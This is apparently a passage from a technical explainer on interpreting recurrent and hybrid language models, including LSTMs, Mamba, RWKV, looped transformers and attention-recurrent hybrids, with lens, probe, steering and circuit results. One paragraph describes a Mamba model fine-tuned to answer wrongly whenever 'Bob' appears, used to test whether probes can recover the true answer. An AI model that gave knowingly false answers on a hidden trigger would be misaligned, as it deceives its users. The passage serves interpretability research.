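cₜ = fₜ ∘ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ∘ gₜ

Here g is the new content, ∘ multiplies vectors coordinate by coordinate, and the forget gate f and input gate i contain numbers between 0 and 1. Substituting the rule into itself gives

cₜ = Σ (iⱼ ∘ fⱼ₊₁ ∘ … ∘ fₜ) ∘ gⱼ

so the cell state is a weighted sum of everything the network has written. The weights shrink quickly, however. If the forget gate stays at 0.9, only 0.5 per cent of a contribution remains after 50 tokens. At 0.99, about 61 per cent remains.

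The gates and the new content also depend on the network's previous output, which is a non-linear function of the cell state. In *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018) tested how much this dependence matters for the content. On a standard language-modelling test, their LSTM had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 83.9. When they computed the new content from the current word alone, perplexity was 80.5, but without the gates it rose to 140.9. The weighted sum therefore seems to account for most of the LSTM's performance, which makes an LSTM easier to decompose than it appears from its full equations.

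A transformer's residual stream has no forget gate. Whatever a component writes keeps a weight of 1 until the end, unless another component cancels it. (A reply to the forum question *Please help me with intuition for the transformer residual stream?* notes that it took 18 years for the LSTM's additive idea to reach deep feedforward networks.)

The two sums also give researchers different information. An LSTM's sum runs over tokens, and the same weights produce every term, so it shows when something entered memory but not which part of the network was responsible. A transformer's sum runs over layers, each with its own weights, so each term belongs to a particular component. Researchers can look at the attention pattern to find which token the information came from. In the "Dursleys" example, the induction head at the second "urs" attends to the first "leys". A classic recurrent network has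 no such record, because by then its state has mixed the two tokens with everything in between.

### Mamba has a stream and a state

Recent recurrent language models such as Mamba and RWKV also have a residual stream, to which each layer adds its output, as in a transformer. The stream carries information from layer to layer at one token. Each layer also keeps a recurrent state, which carries information from token to token.

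Mamba's state update has no tanh. For one channel, meaning one coordinate of the layer's internal input, it is

hₜ = Aₜ hₜ₋₁ + Bₜ xₜ

yₜ = Cₜ hₜ

where x and y are numbers and h is a short vector. A is a diagonal matrix with entries between 0 and 1, so it works like a forget gate. The layer computes A, B and C afresh at every token. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, unrolled this rule. The third output, for example, is

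y₃ = C₃A₃A₂B₁ x₁ + C₃A₃B₂ x₂ + C₃B₃ x₃

In general, the weight from token i back to token j is

αᵢⱼ = Cᵢ Aᵢ Aᵢ₋₁ … Aⱼ₊₁ Bⱼ

This looks much like attention. C acts as a query from the current token, B as a key from the earlier one, and the A's reduce the weight according to what came in between. If the state is a single number, every B is 1, A₂ is 0.9, A₃ is 0.5 and C₃ is 2, then

y₃ = 0.9 x₁ + 1.0 x₂ + 2.0 x₃

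These weights add up to 3.9 rather than 1 because Mamba has no softmax to normalize them. They can also be negative. A transformer's attention score depends only on the two tokens it compares and their positions, whereas in Mamba any token in between can erase the connection by making A small.

The unrolled weights are exact, but they are harder to use than attention patterns. Every channel has its own set, and Ali and colleagues estimate that Mamba has about a thousand times as many attention matrices as a transformer. They average over channels to draw a readable map, which can hide differences between channels. The input x has also passed through a short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it, and then through a non-linear function. Freezing the weights therefore does not make the layer linear in the residual stream, whereas freezing the attention pattern does make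 an attention head linear.

Mamba-2 is closer to attention in form. Its state is a matrix, and *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (2026) gives its update, which with one scaling factor folded into b is

Sₜ = Aₜ Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ bₜᵀ

yₜ = Sₜ cₜ

In Mamba-2, each token writes its input x into the state under the key b, and the layer reads the state with the query c. A transformer stores every key and value separately, while Mamba-2 adds them all into one fixed-size matrix, where they can interfere.

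### Which transformer tools carried over?

Methods that need only a residual stream should work with little change on recurrent models that have one, such as Mamba and RWKV. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) found in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* that most of the methods they tried did. The tuned lens decoded the residual streams of Mamba and RWKV better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth, as they do in transformers.

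They also fine-tuned Mamba to give wrong answers whenever a prompt mentioned "Bob". Linear probes trained only on prompts about "Alice" could still recover the right answer from the stream when Bob appeared. Steering, which adds a vector to the stream, worked moderately well. It changed the probability of a target behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba, compared with 0.2 in a transformer of similar size, and it had almost no effect on some behaviours in either model.

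Paulo and colleagues then steered the recurrent state itself. They gave RWKV an instruction to write in English and another to use French, and subtracted the state after the first from the state after the second. Adding the difference once, just before the reply, made the model tell a story in French about a dog. Steering both the stream and the state had slightly more effect than steering either alone, but less than the sum of their separate effects, probably because a change to the stream also changes the state.

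Finding a circuit is harder because the researcher has to follow information between tokens. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso tried this on a 48-layer model with 370 million parameters in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*. Each prompt named three people, such as "Isaac, Lucas and Lauren", and stopped partway through a second sentence in which two of them give something to the third. The model predicted the third person's name about 96 per cent of the time.

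Mamba's stream is a sum, so the researchers could patch the connection between any two layers exactly as in a transformer. Several tests pointed to layer 39. Its convolution moves each name one position forward, so the state stores "Isaac" when the layer processes the comma after it. When they subtracted a name's average representation there and added another's, the model ranked the intended name higher more than 95 per cent of the time. Layer 39 then writes the relevant information almost entirely at the last token. Cutting its other outgoing connections reduced the accuracy of the circuit they had found only from 85.2 to 83.8 per cent.

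This is a success for the method, but the account is much less complete than the one for GPT-2, where researchers could identify what most classes of head do. Layer 39 represents a name differently when it appears for the second time, so earlier layers must have compared the names. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did not work out how the earlier layers do this, or how later layers turn layer 39's output into an answer.

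### What the stream leaves out

A lens on Mamba's residual stream can miss information the model keeps in its recurrent state. Wang and Reid measured this in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (September 2026) by fitting one Jacobian lens to the stream and another to the state. For the state lens, they averaged the effect of small changes in the state on the final residual stream, including effects that pass through later states. They then checked how highly each lens ranked a known intermediate concept, such as the result of the first step in a calculation. The scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how well the lens recovers the concept, not whether the model answers correctly.

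| Task, in Mamba-2 | Stream | State | Both | Both, with the state shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.515 |
| Correcting a typo | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.350 |
| Two-step questions | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.431 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.117 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.092 |

The state gave better scores on all six kinds of task in the study, five of which appear here. The last column is a control in which the state's coordinates are in the wrong order. It shows that most of the gain on arithmetic and typos comes from real information in the state, but most of the small gain on poetry does not.

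One prompt was a question about what borders the US state that contains the Space Needle. At one layer, the state lens ranked "Seattle" first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the stream, "Seattle" dropped out of the top 100 at every layer while the model processed "its northern border", then returned at the last token. But the state does not always hold more than the stream. In a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, "May" appeared in the stream but never reached the state lens's top 100.

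A transformer's residual stream at the current token, like Mamba's, can lack earlier information, since attention can retrieve it from previous tokens when needed. But a transformer keeps a separate vector for every token at every layer, so a researcher can check each one, while Mamba compresses all the text so far into its states.

Wang and Reid found it harder to change the model's answer than to read the concept. When they swapped one concept for another in both the stream and the state, Mamba-2 gave the answer that fit the new concept on 7 of 90 two-step questions. Pythia-2.8B, a transformer of similar size, did so on 5 of 90 when they edited its stream, so recurrence is probably not the main reason for the failures. Another type of edit put the intended word among Mamba-2's five most likely next tokens in 333 of 335 trials of a simpler task, but on two-step questions it often made models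 output the new concept itself instead of using it to find the answer. There is therefore stronger evidence that the state contains these concepts than that the model reasons with them along the directions the lens finds.

### Understanding a recurrent network without the sum

Researchers studied recurrent networks long before Mamba. Barez and colleagues describe work from the early 1990s that followed a network's state as it read a sentence, or extracted a finite-state machine from the network. In 2015 and 2016, other researchers found single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Claude 3.5 Haiku also represents line length, but along a curve.

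A more general method treats the state as a point that moves over time. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, looked for places where it stops or nearly stops. If F(h) is the velocity of the state h, they minimise

q(h) = ½ |F(h)|²

from many starting points. Where q is zero, the state does not move, and close to such a fixed point the network behaves almost linearly. At a stable fixed point, nearby states move towards it. At a saddle, they approach along most directions but move away along one or a few.

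Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to remember whether the last pulse on each of three inputs was positive or negative, which gives eight possible memories. They found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each memory, and most of the others were saddles with a single unstable direction. To change a memory, a pulse has to push the state past one of these saddles. When they gradually increased the strength of a pulse, the state came closer to the saddle and finally crossed to the new memory.

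Fixed-point analysis explains a recurrent network's computation without assigning a share of it to any unit. It suits a network that must hold a few stable values. It is harder to apply to language, because a fixed point exists only for a particular constant input, and in text the input changes with every token.

Another study succeeded by reading the weights, much as Elhage and colleagues did for transformers. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The network has three LSTM layers that work on a grid, each with 32 channels, and it runs them three times before every move. Each channel stores one number for each square of the board.

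In 59 of the 96 channels, called path channels, these numbers represent the plan. A high value in a "right" channel, for example, means that a box (or in some channels the player) will move right from that square. When the researchers erased the path channels' memory of previous steps, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Erasing the memory of 37 randomly chosen path channels still caused a drop of 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels does not explain the difference.

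The weights between these channels show how the network builds a plan. One pattern of weights extends a path by a square in the same direction, and a weaker pattern lets it turn. Paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so an alternative path can form.

Reusing the same weights is an advantage here, because one small set of weights explains every extension of the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues also used this finding to intervene successfully. The network had trained on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after they multiplied the extension weights by 1.4. The explanation is still partial, because 21 channels have no clear meaning. The task is also unusually favourable for interpretation, because every number in the state corresponds to a location on the board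 that a person can look up.

### Transformers that loop

Some transformers also reuse their weights. A looped transformer sends the stream through the same layers several times, so it is recurrent across depth instead of across tokens. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) studies two of them by treating each use of a layer as a separate layer. Ouro runs 48 layers four times, which gives 192 unrolled layers. Huginn runs a core of four layers 16 times, with two ordinary layers before it and two after.

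In looped transformers such as Ouro and Huginn, layers add to the stream as usual within one pass, but the stream is no longer a plain sum across passes. Ouro normalises the stream between passes, which rescales everything written earlier. Huginn uses a learned matrix to combine the stream with the original embedded input before each pass. Contributions from earlier passes therefore go through that matrix repeatedly, much as in a classic recurrent network but without the tanh.

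Both models also rebuild information in ways that a list of contributions would not show. Wang and Reid gave Ouro a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot". In the first loop, the lens showed only words for footwear. "Italy" appeared from the second loop onward, but the averaged Jacobian did not carry it from one loop to the next. Wang and Reid conclude that each loop turns its result into something close to output tokens, which the next loop interprets afresh. The information could still have crossed between loops, because the layers are non-linear and an average linear map can miss it. But edits to Ouro lasted only if they were made in every remaining loop, which fits Wang and Reid's explanation.

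Huginn recomputes the answer to a simple question at every pass, rather than storing it in the stream, even though the answer stays readable through all 16 passes. When researchers cut off the repeated input from the eighth pass onwards, the answer's median rank in the vocabulary fell from 11 to 2,749 within one pass and then to about 40,000, no better than chance. When they instead replaced the repeated input with another prompt's, even as late as the twelfth pass, the model always gave the new prompt's answer. Ablating a component in a single early pass could therefore make it look unimportant, because later passes could make up for the loss, as later components do during self-repair in GPT-2.

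Reusing weights also makes some of the work easier. Lenses fitted separately for different passes of Huginn were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9991, so a lens from one pass works for another.

### Hybrids of Mamba and attention

Many recent open-weight models mix attention and recurrent layers, mainly to save computation on long texts. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) reports that, among small models, Qwen3.5 4B has three recurrent layers for each attention layer, RecurrentGemma 2B has two and Granite-4.0-H 1B has nine. All the layers in such a model write to one residual stream, so the sum across depth still includes both kinds. Information can travel between tokens through either attention patterns or recurrent states.

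*Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) tested the hypothesis that hybrids use only their attention layers to look up earlier information. Two later studies found a larger role for the recurrent layers. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave hybrids a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value paired with one of the words. In Qwen3.5-9B, the attention layer that finds the value depends on the three recurrent layers just before it. When the researchers replaced those layers' output at the last token with their output from a question about a different word, the model answered that other question 99 per cent of the time.

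This is Q-composition with recurrent layers as the writers, because their output mainly determines the attention layer's query. An ablation test that measured only accuracy would have missed it. Removing the same three layers cut the attention on the right pair from 0.83 to 0.06, but accuracy stayed at 100 per cent because later attention layers compensated. In a smaller Qwen model without this backup, removing the corresponding layers reduced accuracy to 13 per cent.

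Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, studied questions that need two lookups. If the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the office, a model asked where the ball is has to work out first that Alice has it. They copied the stream at the last token into another story, in which Alice is in the garden. The model should then favour "garden" if the copied stream carries "Alice", or "office" if it already carries the answer.

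In the hybrids that alternate the two kinds of layer, the recurrent layers carried "Alice" forward, and the attention layers made most of the change from "Alice" to a place. In Nemotron-H, attention accounted for 95 per cent of that change on one version of the task, although only 4 of the 28 layers that move information between tokens use attention. But the recurrent states can also supply an answer directly. Kale and colleagues wrote a different fact into the states of the recurrent layers that come after the last attention layer. In four of the seven hybrids they tested, this multiplied the odds of the corresponding answer by 1.3 to 2.7. The streams at earlier tokens and the attention patterns did not change, so a circuit drawn only from those would not have shown where the new answer came from.
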